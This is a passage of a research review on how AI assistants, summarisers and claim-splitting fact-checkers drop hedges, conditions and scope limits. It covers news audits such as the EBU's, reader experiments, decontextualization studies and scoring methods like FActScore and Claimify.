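The share of answers with significant context faults ranged from 4% to 24% across broadcasters, and the share with significant faults in separating opinion from fact ranged from 1% to 17%. The EBU suggests that assistants may work less well in some languages, but accepts that journalists probably also applied different standards, despite shared training materials. It does not report how often two journalists would agree about the same answer.

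The journalists also work for organisations that compete with assistants for readers. One of those organisations, CBC/Radio-Canada, was suing OpenAI at the time. Hiding the assistants' names stopped the journalists from favouring one over another, but they could still have judged all four too harshly, so the comparison between assistants is more reliable than the overall rates.

### Changes between 2024 and 2026

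The BBC had run a smaller audit of the same four assistants in December 2024, so its own results give some idea of the trend. Between that audit and the 2025 one, the share of its answers with any significant fault fell from 51% to 37%. Context faults fell from 22% to 13%, and faults in separating opinion from fact fell from 12% to 3%. The samples were fairly small, at 362 and 237 answers, and the BBC used paid versions of some assistants in the first round. In the second, the broadcasters had to choose questions further ahead, so fewer were about developing stories, and easier questions could explain part of the improvement.

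The products have since changed. By October 2025, when the EBU published its results, a basic version of GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model. The EBU (2025) said in a press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still used the 2025 figures the following summer. By then, 10% of people were using chatbots for news, according to a Reuters Institute survey the article cites.

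For its 2026 audit, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and marked the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Many answers were accurate, but where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, several chatbots left out the necessary caveats and presented one nation's rules as if they applied to the whole UK.

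This error drops a scope restriction, and it can make people lose money or a legal right. Full Fact compared the chatbots' answers with reference answers written by its own staff, not with the pages the chatbots had used. The audit therefore tested factuality, so a chatbot could have failed by repeating a page that was itself too broad.

### Three lost qualifications

In one answer in the EBU audit, ChatGPT changed a finding by leaving out a scope restriction. It told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of the "219 analyzed extreme weather events" of 2024. According to its source, researchers had recorded 219 weather disasters but had enough information to study only 29, and climate change had intensified 25 of those. The error lowers the share from 86% to 11%. A reader would conclude that climate change had no effect on most of the 219 disasters, although 190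 of them had not been studied.

Another answer kept a hedge but dropped the probability. After the 2025 earthquake in Myanmar, a US Geological Survey model gave a 35% probability that the death toll was between 10,000 and 100,000. Gemini told the Spanish broadcaster RTVE that the agency had initially estimated that the toll "could exceed 10,000". The forecast supports this, so the answer would pass an entailment test. But "could" fits a probability of 1% as well as one of 90%, and people deciding how much aid to send would want to know the probability.

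In the third case, the British consumer organisation Which? asked ChatGPT "Do I need travel insurance?" ChatGPT answered that insurance was mandatory for visits to countries in Europe's Schengen area, but it is mandatory only for people who travel on a visa. Which? adds that UK residents don't need a visa, which is also too broad, because the visa rule depends on nationality. An Indian citizen who lives in London generally does need a visa, and therefore insurance. Which? checked the answer against the law and not against ChatGPT's source, so the case doesn't show whether ChatGPT dropped a condition that its source had stated.

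Cases like these show that assistants drop qualifications from their sources in ordinary use, but they can't show how often, because journalists and researchers picked them from many answers as illustrations. The same assistant may also answer the same question correctly the next time someone asks it.

### Whether readers look at the source

A lost qualification does less harm if readers open the source and find it there, but most probably don't. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Those who do may not read far enough to reach a caveat. Journalists in the EBU audit found that checking a single answer could take several hours.

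Many people see little reason to check AI summaries. In a BBC survey that the EBU cites, just over a third of UK adults said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately, as did almost half of those under 35. Also, 42% of adults said they would trust a news organisation less if an AI summary of its work contained errors. These are survey answers, and people may behave differently when they meet a real error.

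### Summaries and buying decisions

Researchers at the University of California San Diego tested whether model-written summaries change what people decide. They had 70 people read either original reviews of products, such as headsets and radios, or a model's summaries of them. People who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the reviews. The university's news article, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, describes the summary readers as 32% more likely to buy, but the difference is 32 percentage points, which is a relative increase of about 62%.

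The sample leaves a lot of uncertainty about the size of the effect. If 35 people had read each version and made one choice each, the margin of error would be about 20 percentage points either way. Several choices per person would narrow it somewhat.

The researchers also chose examples in which the summary had drastically changed the review's framing, for instance from negative to positive. Across all their tests, 26.5% of summaries changed the sentiment of the original. If each of those had the full 32-point effect and the rest had none, the average effect would be about 8 points. The real average is probably smaller, because participants saw the extreme cases.

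When a summary turns a negative review positive, it has usually lost more than a hedge, but lost qualifications could be part of the cause because the models tended to leave out nuances that came later in a text. For example, if a reviewer praised a headset's sound and then added that it hurt after an hour, a summary that stopped at the sound would make the reviewer seem satisfied. The experiment did not separate such omissions from other changes in tone, so it can't show how much a single missing reservation affects a buyer.

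The summaries came from models that are now old or small, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and several open models with 3 to 27 billion parameters, so the 26.5% figure is a poor guide to current assistants. The effect on readers should hold for longer, because people respond to a summary's wording whichever model wrote it.

### How laypeople, scientists and chatbots read the same claim

Peters and colleagues changed much less of the text. In their survey, putting a generic conclusion in the past tense or adding a hedge only slightly reduced how widely people thought it applied.

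This suggests that a summary could keep every "may" from its source and still leave many readers believing something too broad. But the participants rated isolated sentences for a survey, and someone deciding whether to take a drug might read the same words more carefully.

Peters and colleagues report that laypeople rated generic conclusions as more widely applicable and more credible than most scientists did. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek gave even higher ratings. A cardiologist who writes "statins reduce cardiovascular events" may expect readers to supply the usual limits, such as the kinds of patients in the trials. Other cardiologists probably will, but a patient may take the sentence to cover nearly everyone.

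A model that copies the cardiologist's sentence word for word has not changed the claim, yet its lay readers will tend to believe something broader than the cardiologist meant. To convey the intended meaning, the model would have to add limits that the source leaves unstated, and a strict check against the source might then mark those limits as unsupported. The chatbots' own ratings suggest that they may not detect when such limits are needed, although a rating on a scale is only indirect evidence of how a model would write.

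### Connecting the audits with the experiments

The audits used real products and real questions, but they combine lost qualifications with other faults. The reader experiments used artificial tasks to test particular changes in wording. Multiplying an audit's error rate by an experiment's effect would not give a valid estimate of the total harm, because the two measure different things. Unlike the San Diego summaries, the 14% of answers that lacked context did not turn negative claims into positive ones, and most of them may have lost something other than a hedge.

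The likely harm also depends on which qualification is missing. The ratings that Peters and colleagues collected suggest that dropping "might" from a research finding probably shifts a reader's belief slightly. If a benefit rule loses one of its conditions, the error can lead anyone who doesn't meet that condition to the wrong decision. Neither experiment tested a missing condition.

Journalists in the EBU audit who rated an inaccuracy as significant were predicting that it could mislead readers, but no readers took part in the audit. The differences that Peters and colleagues found between scientists and laypeople are a reason to doubt such predictions. A journalist who knows a story well may fill in a missing qualification without noticing it is missing, which a reader new to the subject can't do.

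Researchers could test the journalists' predictions using answers from real products in which an audit had found a lost qualification. They would make a second copy of each answer, restoring only the qualification. Ordinary readers would see one version or the other, then report what they believed and what they would do. Comparing their responses would show how much losing the qualification matters to people who use these products.

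## Annotation studies of sentences taken out of context

Writers often state a limit once, in a heading, table caption or opening sentence, and expect readers to apply it to what follows. A later sentence quoted on its own loses that limit, even if it is copied word for word.

Suppose a town council's web page has the heading "Parking for disabled badge holders", followed by the text "These rules apply on Sundays. Parking in the centre is free for up to three hours." The last sentence applies only to badge holders on Sundays, but if a language model copies it alone into an answer, it seems to apply to everyone on any day. The same would happen if the model copied the row "Town centre: free for three hours" from a table without the caption "Sunday charges for badge holders".

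The copied sentence gives no sign that a qualification is missing. It has no unexplained "it" or "they", and it matches the page word for word.

In clinical guidelines, a sentence can depend on a condition stated in an earlier paragraph. Bouffier and Poibeau (2007), in *Automatically Restructuring Practice Guidelines using the GEM DTD*, studied 18 French guidelines. One makes recommendations about bowel examinations for patients whose immune systems are not weakened. A paragraph later, it says that biopsies are not routine if the lining of the ileum, the last part of the small intestine, looks normal. That sentence includes the condition about the ileum but not the patient group it applies to. For patients with weakened immune systems, the guideline says that routine biopsies are necessary.

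Bouffier and Poibeau wrote a program to link each recommendation to its conditions. By default, a heading governs the text up to the next heading, and the introduction to a list governs every item. A condition at the start of a paragraph or sentence governs the whole paragraph, while one inside a sentence governs only that sentence. The program then checks for exceptions, such as "in both cases", which extends earlier conditions to a new sentence. *Analyse et structuration automatique des guides de bonnes pratiques cliniques* (2008) evaluates a program with similar rules and reports that the program correctly identified the reach of conditions in 77% of cases. It failed most often when a condition reached further than the default and only a synonym or a complex construction showed the link.

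### A definition in two parts

In *Decontextualization*, Choi and colleagues define the task of rewriting a sentence so that it can stand alone. A valid rewrite meets two requirements:

1. Readers can interpret it without any surrounding text.
2. Its truth conditions, read alone, are the same as those of the original sentence in its document.

A sentence's truth conditions are what must be the case for it to be true. The parking sentence meets the first requirement but fails the second, because it becomes false when taken out of context. A valid rewrite would be "Parking in the centre is free for badge holders on Sundays for up to three hours."

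The second requirement is that the two sentences be true in exactly the same circumstances. This is stricter than the entailment test, which only catches claims that are stronger than their source, because a rewrite that added an unsupported condition would also fail.

The definition leaves out implicature by design, so a rewrite can lose a warning that the original gave. Suppose a writer answers the question "Does the drug work in children?" with "It worked in adults." Readers will infer that nobody has shown it to work in children. "The drug worked in adults" is a valid rewrite, but someone who reads it without the question has no reason to make that inference.

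Choi and colleagues also assume that the time, place and audience stay the same. A phrase such as "thus far" therefore needs no edit, even though its meaning depends on when it is read. This assumption can hide a limit on a claim. A Scottish health service page can say "Prescriptions are free" without naming Scotland, because its readers live there. The sentence needs no change under the definition, but it would mislead a reader in England, where many people pay for prescriptions. Full Fact's audit found chatbots making this kind of error.

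The definition also assumes that the new readers know as much as the original ones, so it doesn't require a rewrite for patients to spell out limits that cardiologists take for granted.

### What the annotators changed

Choi and colleagues had 28 native English speakers in the United States annotate sentences from English Wikipedia. Annotators saw the whole page and first decided whether the sentence could stand alone after small edits. If it could, they copied in phrases from the page or deleted words that made no sense out of context. If the sentence relied too heavily on a story or on the sentences before it, they marked it infeasible. One annotator handled each of the 11,290 sentences for training models, and five handled each of the 3,890 for testing them.

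In the training data, 60% of sentences needed edits to stand alone, 31% could stand alone unchanged and 9% could not feasibly be edited to stand alone. In the test data, only about 20% could stand alone unchanged and 12% were infeasible to edit. Choi and colleagues suggest that a change to the annotation software may explain the difference.

They also examined 200 sentences by hand to see how often each type of edit occurred. The sample included sentences that needed no edits and sentences that could not feasibly be edited.

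| Edit | Share of sentences (%) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a pronoun or noun phrase | 40.5 | "The copper statue" becomes "The Statue of Liberty" |
| Add a modifier to a noun phrase | 13 | "all fights" becomes "all fights in the Ultimate Fighting Championship" |
| Complete a name | 11.5 | "Meg" becomes "Megan 'Meg' Griffin" |
| Add helpful background (optional) | 10 | "an English naturalist and biologist" after "Charles Darwin" |
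| Add a modifier to the whole sentence | 7 | "at the 2018 Cannes Film Festival" after a film's award |
| Remove a linking phrase | 3.5 | "For instance" |

The 7% figure does not measure how often a sentence loses a limit. The Cannes example, in that category, restores a detail, but the sentence is true without it because the film did win the award. The fighting example, from a different category, restores an essential limit. The original sentence says that rounds in "all fights" can last no longer than five minutes. On its page this is one organisation's rule, but on its own the sentence applies to every fight. Even replacing a noun phrase can restore a limit, as when "the patients" becomes "patients over 60 with diabetes".

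The categories describe grammar, so they don't separate a missing restriction from a missing name, and none covers hedges, conditions or attributions. Someone would have to go through the edits again to count the ones that stop a claim from becoming too broad.

Annotators often disagreed about what to change. Only about a third of individual edits matched another annotator's edit to the same sentence. Many of the differences were harmless, such as whether to explain that a baking competition is a reality television series. When four of the researchers checked 100 annotations, they judged the content of 89 correct and sufficient. Fact-checkers can apply a narrower standard. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) treats missing context as a problem only if it would change the verdict.

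Choi and colleagues also chose easy sentences, aiming for a set in which simple edits would be enough for about 90%. They left out plot summaries, the first sentence of each page and one-sentence paragraphs. In a pilot, they had found news and literary text much harder than encyclopedia text, and within Wikipedia, medical and mathematical articles harder than those on popular history and culture. We can therefore infer little from the shares in the table about drug leaflets, benefit rules or trial reports, where a missing condition can do the most harm.

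### What a trained model left out

Choi and colleagues trained several versions of T5, a Google language model, on the annotations. Each version received the page title, the section headings and the paragraph containing the sentence. Two of the researchers compared the largest version's rewrites with human ones for 100 sentences that needed edits. They judged 67.5% of the model's rewrites to be correct and sufficient, compared with 78.5% of the human ones, although the model's were slightly more fluent.

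The model's main weakness was leaving out context; it rarely invented anything. On the test sentences, 69% of the words it added matched words that annotators had added, but it supplied only 31% of all the words they added. A human annotator, compared with the others in the same way, supplied 49%. Both the model and the annotators sometimes overlooked phrases that look general but refer to something specific in the document, or left out a time that the sentence needed. Either mistake can make a claim too broad.

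A simpler program, which only replaced pronouns and other references with fuller names, supplied 15% of the words. Such a program could turn "they park free" into "badge holders park free", but it couldn't add "on Sundays" to a sentence that has no word to replace.

Choi and colleagues showed people different versions of the answers to 150 questions and asked which they preferred. People chose a human-rewritten sentence over the original in 48% of comparisons and the original in 28%, with no preference in the rest. They also preferred the rewritten sentence to the full paragraph, by 55% to 30%. If the rewritten sentence left out a limit on the claim, readers would need the full paragraph to see it, so they may prefer the version in which they can't notice the omission.

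In *Concise Answers to Complex Questions*, Potluri, Xu and Choi (2023) tested a smaller version of the model on long answers, most from Reddit. People extracted the key sentences from each answer, and the model rewrote the first extracted sentence if it seemed to need context. Crowd workers then rated both the original and rewritten extracts. The table covers the 63 extracts that the model changed.

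| Raters' judgement | Before rewriting (%) | After rewriting (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent | 83.6 | 93.7 |
| Fully answers the question | 56.6 | 70.4 |
| Faithful to the long answer's main idea | 83.1 | 84.1 |

Rewriting made the extracts easier to read and more useful as answers, but it barely changed how faithful raters found them. To assess faithfulness, raters judged only whether an extract captured the main idea, so they could have approved one that had dropped a qualification. Potluri and colleagues examined 60 summaries that were fluent but inadequate in other ways, and found that a few omitted a counterexample or a disclaimer such as "I'm talking about poverty in U.S." That disclaimer is a separate sentence, but it restricts every claim around it.

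### Marking the conditions themselves

Anuyah, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CondRelBench*, label the limit on a claim as part of the claim. They write each claim as

(E₁, R, E₂ | C)

where E₁ and E₂ are two things, R is the relation between them and C is the condition under which the text supports that relation. They give the example of a study in which having two or more births lowered breast cancer risk "only among BRCA1 mutation carriers", women with a particular inherited mutation. Here E₁ is the births, R is "lowers", E₂ is the risk and C is the restriction to carriers. C can be a population, a setting, a time or a dose, so it includes what are called scope restrictions here as well as conditions in the strict sense.

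Annotators extracted 1,397 such claims from 200 research papers on the genetics of prostate cancer and 1,586 from Reddit posts. Two people independently marked 15% of the material. Their F1 agreement on complete claims was 0.92 for the papers and 0.66 for Reddit, so people can label conditions consistently in scientific prose but find it harder in casual writing. Anuyah and colleagues discarded claims on which later reviewers disagreed, which makes the labels more reliable but removes the hardest cases.

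They then asked models to extract the claims. GPT-5.4 mini found both things and the relation between them for 34% of the claims in the papers. It also found the condition for 73% of those claims, but extracted the relation without the correct condition for the other 27%. In paragraphs that the researchers had built from templates and rewritten by hand, it found the condition in 96% of such cases, so artificial text made the task look much easier than it is.

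In a second test, models judged claims against a source text. Each claim kept, dropped, replaced or contradicted the source's condition, or contradicted the relation the source described. Models often correctly accepted the original claim but made mistakes when the condition was missing or different. Small models trained on text from the relevant field preserved conditions best, while models trained to follow instructions often accepted more of the claims that went further than the source.

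This format has no separate place for hedges or attributions. BioScope, the older collection of biomedical texts, marks hedges, but only within single sentences. Neither dataset would record that "These results are preliminary", at the start of a paragraph, weakens the three findings that follow it. To record this, annotators would have to label each finding with every doubt that applies to it, wherever the doubt appears in the document.

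The annotators of the scientific papers worked one paragraph at a time, so if a paper names its patient group only in the methods section, a claim from the results could look as if it weren't limited to that group.

### Prompting models to add the missing context

Later researchers used prompts instead of thousands of training examples. In *Get the Gist?*, Kane and Schubert (2023) gave GPT-3.5 twenty worked examples for each type of edit. The model bracketed the phrases that needed changing and then replaced them, while a program checked that the rest of the sentence stayed much the same. Two experts judged 74.5% of the model's rewrites valid, compared with 87.5% of those written by humans.

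Before deleting or adding anything, the model predicted whether readers could understand the sentence without its context. If it predicted that they could, the process stopped. This check covers only the first half of the definition. The parking sentence is understandable on its own, so a correct prediction would leave it without "badge holders" or "Sundays".

In *Improving Zero-shot Sentence Decontextualisation with Content Selection and Planning*, Deng, Chen and Vlachos (2025) had models choose the missing context before rewriting a sentence. The model splits the text into short units, roughly clauses, and identifies the units in the target sentence that depend on others. It then selects the related units from the paragraph and adds their content to the sentence. With GPT-4o, this raised the score for matching human edits from 0.37 with a plain prompt to 0.50, close to the 0.52 of the largest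 trained T5 model. GPT-4o selected an average of 23 words from paragraphs that averaged 137.

The method counts conditions, contrasts and times among the relations worth adding, so unlike GPT-3.5's stopping question, it prompts the model to look for an "if" elsewhere in the paragraph. But it excludes attribution. Deng and colleagues explain that human rewrites stay close to the original sentence, so a score based on matching them may penalise extra information. If a paragraph begins "According to the manufacturer" and a later sentence says that a battery lasts ten hours, the method doesn't instruct the model to restore the manufacturer's name, and adding it may lower the score.

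Models don't always add the context a sentence needs. One source sentence said that players receive rewards at the end of each season. The human rewrite added the name of the game, Clash Royale. The model instead added that there were nine leagues and when they were introduced, so its sentence was longer but still seemed to apply to any game with seasons.

### Scientific excerpts

Scientific papers are harder because the missing information is often far from the excerpt. Newman, Soldaini and colleagues (2023) collected 289 excerpts from papers on language processing for *A Question Answering Framework for Decontextualizing User-facing Snippets from Scientific Documents*. The surrounding paragraph contained all the context needed for only 20.8% of them, or 51.1% when combined with the abstract. For Wikipedia sentences, the paragraph and title are enough in 80% to 90% of cases. Five researchers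 who tried both tasks took an average of about five minutes per scientific excerpt and a minute and a half per Wikipedia sentence.

Newman and colleagues divided the work into three steps. One person writes questions about what is unclear in the excerpt, another answers them from the paper, and a third adds the answers in square brackets so readers can see which words are not the original author's. For example, "We test our system" becomes "[Bansal et al., 2017] test [their] system", which also tells readers whose work it is, as "we" did in the paper.

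The researchers then had GPT-3 and GPT-4 models carry out the steps. Two of the researchers judged 38% of the resulting excerpts convincing, against 33% when a model did everything in one step. With only 60 excerpts, that difference could easily be due to chance. They also found that 45% of the three-step rewrites still lacked relevant information or raised new questions, as did 34% of the human rewrites.

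Models had more trouble deciding what to ask and finding the answers than they did rewriting the sentences. When Newman and colleagues supplied questions and answers written by people, the score for adding the right words rose from 0.146 to 0.527.

For qualified claims, the first step, in which the model asks questions about unclear language, is the most likely to fail. The prompt told the model to write "No questions" if the language was clear. The model asks about an unfamiliar abbreviation but not about "the treatment reduced pain", even if the paper tested the treatment only on athletes. A better prompt might tell the model to always ask whom the claim covers, under what conditions it holds and how sure the authors are.

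Newman and colleagues also removed all references to tables and figures, because their contents are hard to fit into a sentence. If a table caption says that the results come from a single hospital, the reader has no reference to that caption.

### Documents cut into passages

Retrieval systems create the same problem on a large scale. They usually cut each document into passages in advance, often paragraphs or overlapping windows of 100 words. If a cut falls between "These rules apply on Sundays" and the parking rule, a search can return the rule alone, leaving the Sunday condition out of the text the model uses to write its answer. The missing words can also affect the search itself, since a question about "badge holders" may not match a passage that doesn't mention them.

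Choi and colleagues tested whether rewriting sentences before indexing them helps a search. They used about 7,000 Wikipedia pages and had their model rewrite each sentence where it thought this necessary and possible. They compared how many questions each type of passage could answer for a given computing cost, which they estimated as

cost = (question length + 1 + passage length)²

Computation grows with the square of the input's length, so with a ten-word question, a 100-word passage takes about seven times as much computation to process as a 30-word sentence. Rewritten sentences came close to the success rate of 100-word passages with a tenth of the computation, and they did better than unedited sentences given the same amount of computation.

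The experiment counted a passage as successful if it contained an accepted answer. For the question "How long can I park for free?", any passage with "three hours" would count, even if it didn't mention badge holders. The experiment therefore shows that added context makes short passages more efficient to search, but it doesn't show that added context preserves conditions.

Deng and colleagues measured the effect on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia passage. Rewriting the first piece of evidence before searching for the next raised the retrieval score (F1), which had little room to rise, from 98.7 to 99.2. Rewriting the evidence before answering raised the answer score from 85.7 to 87.3. In two of their examples, the rewrite replaces "she" or "the team" with a name, which helps a program connect two facts but again provides little evidence about conditions.

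The ConditionalQA results come closer to measuring this loss. In tests by Lin and colleagues, GPT-3.5 scored lower when it read passages chosen by a search program than when it read whole pages, partly because the search missed some conditions. Reading whole pages avoids taking passages out of context, but it takes more computation and becomes impractical when the answer could be in any of thousands of documents.

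A simpler step is to attach the page title and section heading to every passage. Choi and colleagues attached the title in their search test, and their annotation pilots found that titles were crucial and headings often necessary. On the parking page, the heading would restore "badge holders" but not "Sundays", because the Sunday limit is in an ordinary sentence. To restore that limit, a program would have to work out how much of the text the sentence applies to, as Bouffier and Poibeau's program did for medical conditions.

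## Experiments on splitting text into separately checked claims

Fact-checking programs often take statements out of context on purpose. They split an answer into short claims and check each one separately, a method called claim decomposition. The best-known version is FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023. Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024), in *DNDSCORE*, describe how it works. A language model breaks a passage, such as a biography, into "atomic" facts. A second model reads each fact beside text from a trusted source, such as Wikipedia, and answers "True or False?" The score is

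FActScore = supported facts ÷ all facts

A biography with 30 supported facts out of 40 therefore scores 75%.

Splitting a long answer into short claims shows which parts of it are wrong. But the checker receives only the short claims, so if the splitter drops a qualification, the checker checks a different claim from the one in the answer. Wanner and colleagues give the example of a biography that calls Quentin Tarantino one of the most influential directors of 1930s cinema. This is false, since Tarantino was born in 1963, but one of the pieces, "He was a director", is true. The checker can catch the error only if another piece mentions the 1930s.

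Conditions can disappear in the same way. Suppose an airline refunds passengers who cancel within 24 hours, and a chatbot tells them they have a week. If the splitter reduces this to "passengers can get a refund", the claim being checked no longer contains the mistake. A lost hedge tends to make a correct answer look wrong instead. If an answer correctly says that a drug may cause headaches, but the splitter produces "the drug causes headaches", that claim may fail the check and lower the answer's score.

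### Which splits are safe

Pommeret, Gerald and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Atomic Propositions Help Weak Extractors*, give a logical criterion for splitting a statement. They measure the information in a statement S by how few possible situations make it true:

I(S) = −log₂(situations in which S is true ÷ all possible situations)

A split is safe if the piece contains less information than the whole, and bad if it contains as much or more.

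In the example, a cat and a dog may each be in the kitchen or not, which gives four possible situations. "The cat is in the kitchen" is true in two of them, so it contains 1 bit of information, and so does "the dog is in the kitchen". The table shows whether the claim about the dog can safely stand alone.

| Whole statement | True in | Information (bits) | Splitting off "the dog is in the kitchen" (1 bit) |
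|---|---|---|---|
| The cat and the dog are in the kitchen | 1 of 4 | 2 | safe |
| The cat or the dog is in the kitchen | 3 of 4 | 0.42 | bad |
| The dog is in the kitchen if the cat is | 3 of 4 | 0.42 | bad |

The last two rows match because "Q if P" is equivalent to "not P, or Q" in classical logic. Splitting off Q as a separate claim is therefore the same mistake as splitting off one half of an "or" statement.

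The entailment test gives the same answers here, but it is the better rule because the criterion compares only amounts of information and can pass a piece that the original statement doesn't imply. For example, the statement "If any of the three lifts is running, all three alarms are on" contains 2.09 bits, and the piece "at least one lift is running" contains only 0.19. The split therefore passes the criterion, even though the statement doesn't imply that any lift is running.

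Ordinary conditionals also don't always follow classical logic, in which "Q if P" is true whenever P is false. By that rule, "You travel free if you were born on the Moon" is true of every passenger, whatever the railway's rules say. A checker that read conditionals this way would accept any invented rule whose condition nobody meets. In other sentences, "if" doesn't limit the claim at all. In the philosopher J. L. Austin's example, "There are biscuits on the sideboard if you want them," the biscuits are there either way, so a splitter can safely drop the "if" clause.

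The criterion doesn't cover hedges, or qualifiers such as "most" and "according to the manufacturer". For example, "The drug may cause headaches" is a single unit in this kind of logic because it contains no "and", "or" or "if".

Pommeret and colleagues also trained a small model to split text, but to extract facts for databases, not to check answers. Its instructions require full names in place of pronouns but don't mention "or" or "if". The researchers checked only part of the output by hand and don't guarantee that it follows their criterion.

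### Adding enough context, but not too much

One remedy is to put the missing context back into each short claim, but every added detail must also be checked. Gunjal and Durrett (2024) therefore set two requirements in *Molecular Facts*. The claim must stand alone with its original meaning, as in the definition by Choi and colleagues. Among the rewrites that meet this requirement, the best is the one that the most documents would support.

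Their example is a claim about Ann Jansson, a name that more than one person has. Adding "the Swedish footballer" makes clear who the claim is about. Adding her date of birth and club as well would make the claim harder to confirm, because many articles about her omit them.

Gunjal and Durrett measured the harm of adding too much detail when rewriting a claim, using 812 claims from ChatGPT's answers. In one case, the short claim was "The album was released in 2018", and the rewrite called it the "Blackpink in Your Area" compilation album. They had a model write an article that supported the other facts in the answer but didn't say that the album was a compilation. If a checker accepts the short claim but rejects the longer one, it has marked a correct date as wrong because the article doesn't say what kind of album it was.

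They inspected the cases that the checker flagged and judged that 1.7% of claims had this problem when the prompt discouraged additions, and 9.6% when it didn't. These rates are low for a single claim, but a biography can contain dozens of claims. However, the articles were built to expose the problem, so real evidence would probably cause it less often.

Many of the flagged additions were necessary. One rewrite changed "All taxes must be paid by April 15" to "In the US, all taxes must be paid by April 15." The addition restores a limit on where the claim applies, and a checker is right to reject the longer claim if it lacks evidence about the US.

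Adding context thus makes a claim truer to its source, but it also makes it harder to tell which part is wrong when the claim fails. A second test, on 726 claims about people who share a name, shows both effects. The checker reached the right verdict, using a document about the right person, for 68.7% of the short claims, 74.7% of those rewritten with Gunjal and Durrett's own method, and 76.2% of those rewritten with the simple prompt that added context freely. But when Gunjal and Durrett examined 25 rewrites from each method, they found too much context in 56% of the simple prompt's and 24% of their own.

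The method first uses a model to check whether a claim's main subject could be confused with something else of the same name. If so, it adds a description such as a job or a place. It has no step that checks for a missing "if" or "may", although the definition would require such a step.

### Checking a short claim beside its context

Wanner and colleagues use a splitter that writes each claim twice, once in short form and once with context. The checker receives both versions and the source document, but judges only the short claim, using the longer one as context.

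Wanner and colleagues tested this method, DnDScore, on biographies written by 12 language models. It changed about 17% of the verdicts reached by checking the short claims alone, nearly all from false to true. Many short claims had failed only because it was unclear who "she" was. The average score rose from 36% to 52%. Wanner and colleagues support the new verdicts with examples but don't compare them with human labels, so the higher score doesn't by itself show that the method is more accurate.

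In one example, the short claim was that the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera began his wrestling career. The version with context gave him another wrestler's real name. That version failed when checked alone, but DnDScore accepted the short claim and ignored the wrong name.

This helps with names but could do harm with conditions. In the airline example, the short claim would be "passengers can get a refund" and the context would add "if they cancel within a week". A checker told to judge only the short claim could accept it despite the wrong deadline. The mistake would then count only if the splitter had also made a separate claim about the deadline. The biographies can't show how often that would happen.

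### When missing context changes the verdict

In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Dasha Metropolitansky and Jonathan Larson of Microsoft Research introduce a test for whether a claim is missing context. Context counts as missing only if adding it would change the verdict on the claim. They also introduce Claimify, a tool that splits text into claims.

Their main example is a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles, in which the host Jane Doe's free-market views "clashed with John Smith's support for government regulations". A splitter extracts "John Smith supports government regulations." The test has three steps:

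1. A model writes the fullest version of the claim, adding that Smith expressed this support in the latest episode of Doe's podcast on electric vehicles.
2. A program searches the web for evidence on the short claim, then searches separately for evidence on the full one.
3. A checker judges each claim against its own evidence.

A search for the short claim might find Smith opposing regulation of AI or healthcare, so that claim fails. A search for the full claim might find the episode, so that claim passes. The different verdicts show that the short claim needed the context.

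Suppose the first search instead found Smith supporting regulation of hospitals. Both claims would pass, but the hospital evidence wouldn't support the claim about the podcast. Metropolitansky and Larson don't count this as a desirable outcome either, because the correct verdict rests on the wrong evidence. By contrast, a claim that "the court" halted the Florida recount and helped secure George W. Bush's presidency needs no further detail, because a search will find the right court.

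The study used GPT-4o to compare four splitters on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. VeriScore (2024) extracts only checkable claims and keeps limits such as dates in them. Google's SAFE splits the text first, then adds context. DnD is the splitter from DnDScore. The table gives percentages, and its results on context come from the tests that used Google Search.

| Splitter | Extracted claims that the text entails | Checkable information that the claims cover | Desirable outcome on context |
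|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0 | 87.6 | 80.6 |
| VeriScore | 99.2 | 56.1 | 78.3 |
| SAFE | 96.6 | 87.4 | 78.2 |
| DnD | 89.1 | 92.2 | 78.4 |

For every splitter, adding the missing context changed the verdict on about 12% of claims. In most of the other undesirable cases, the short claim was accepted based on evidence that didn't support the full one. VeriScore's claims were almost always faithful to the text but omitted nearly half of its checkable information.

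The context test can't detect a lost condition because it requires the full claim to entail the short one. Adding a date or place to the short claim meets this requirement, but adding a condition or hedge violates it.

Lost hedges and conditions should therefore appear in the entailment column, but the published figures don't separate them from other errors. A splitter could score 99% and still drop the condition from half the claims that came from conditional sentences, if those made up only 2% of all claims.

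Claimify also removes some hedged statements before it extracts anything. It discarded the sentence "This could revolutionize transplantation, wound healing, organ function and lifespan" because "could" made it speculative. It kept the part of another sentence about threats to certain organisms but removed the warning that they "may not survive much longer without conservation efforts".

Leaving out forecasts makes sense in a test of factuality, since nobody can yet verify them, but a test of faithfulness can check a forecast against its source as easily as any other claim. If forecasts are left out, an answer that changes a source's "will" to "could" might not be checked at all. The coverage figures wouldn't record this as an omission, because they count only information classed as verifiable.

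### Storing qualifiers in separate slots

TriQua, a system by Liu and colleagues, keeps a claim and its limits together but scores them separately. It stores the core of the claim as a subject, a relation and an object, and attaches each limit as a labelled qualifier. A claim with m qualifiers counts as m + 1 units, and the score is the share of units that the evidence supports.

Their example sentence gives France's population as 64.5 million as of 2026, excluding overseas departments. TriQua divides it into three units:

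- core: France, has population of, 64.5 million
- time: 2026
- excludes: overseas departments

If a sentence gives a population figure with the wrong year but is otherwise right, TriQua's checker marks only the year as an error, and the sentence scores 2/3. VeriScore would treat the whole sentence as one claim and score it 0. TriQua's result is more informative because it shows that only the year is wrong.

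On 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, TriQua's scores differed from human scores by about 8 percentage points on average, compared with about 9 for VeriScore. TriQua's figure varied slightly with the model that ran it.

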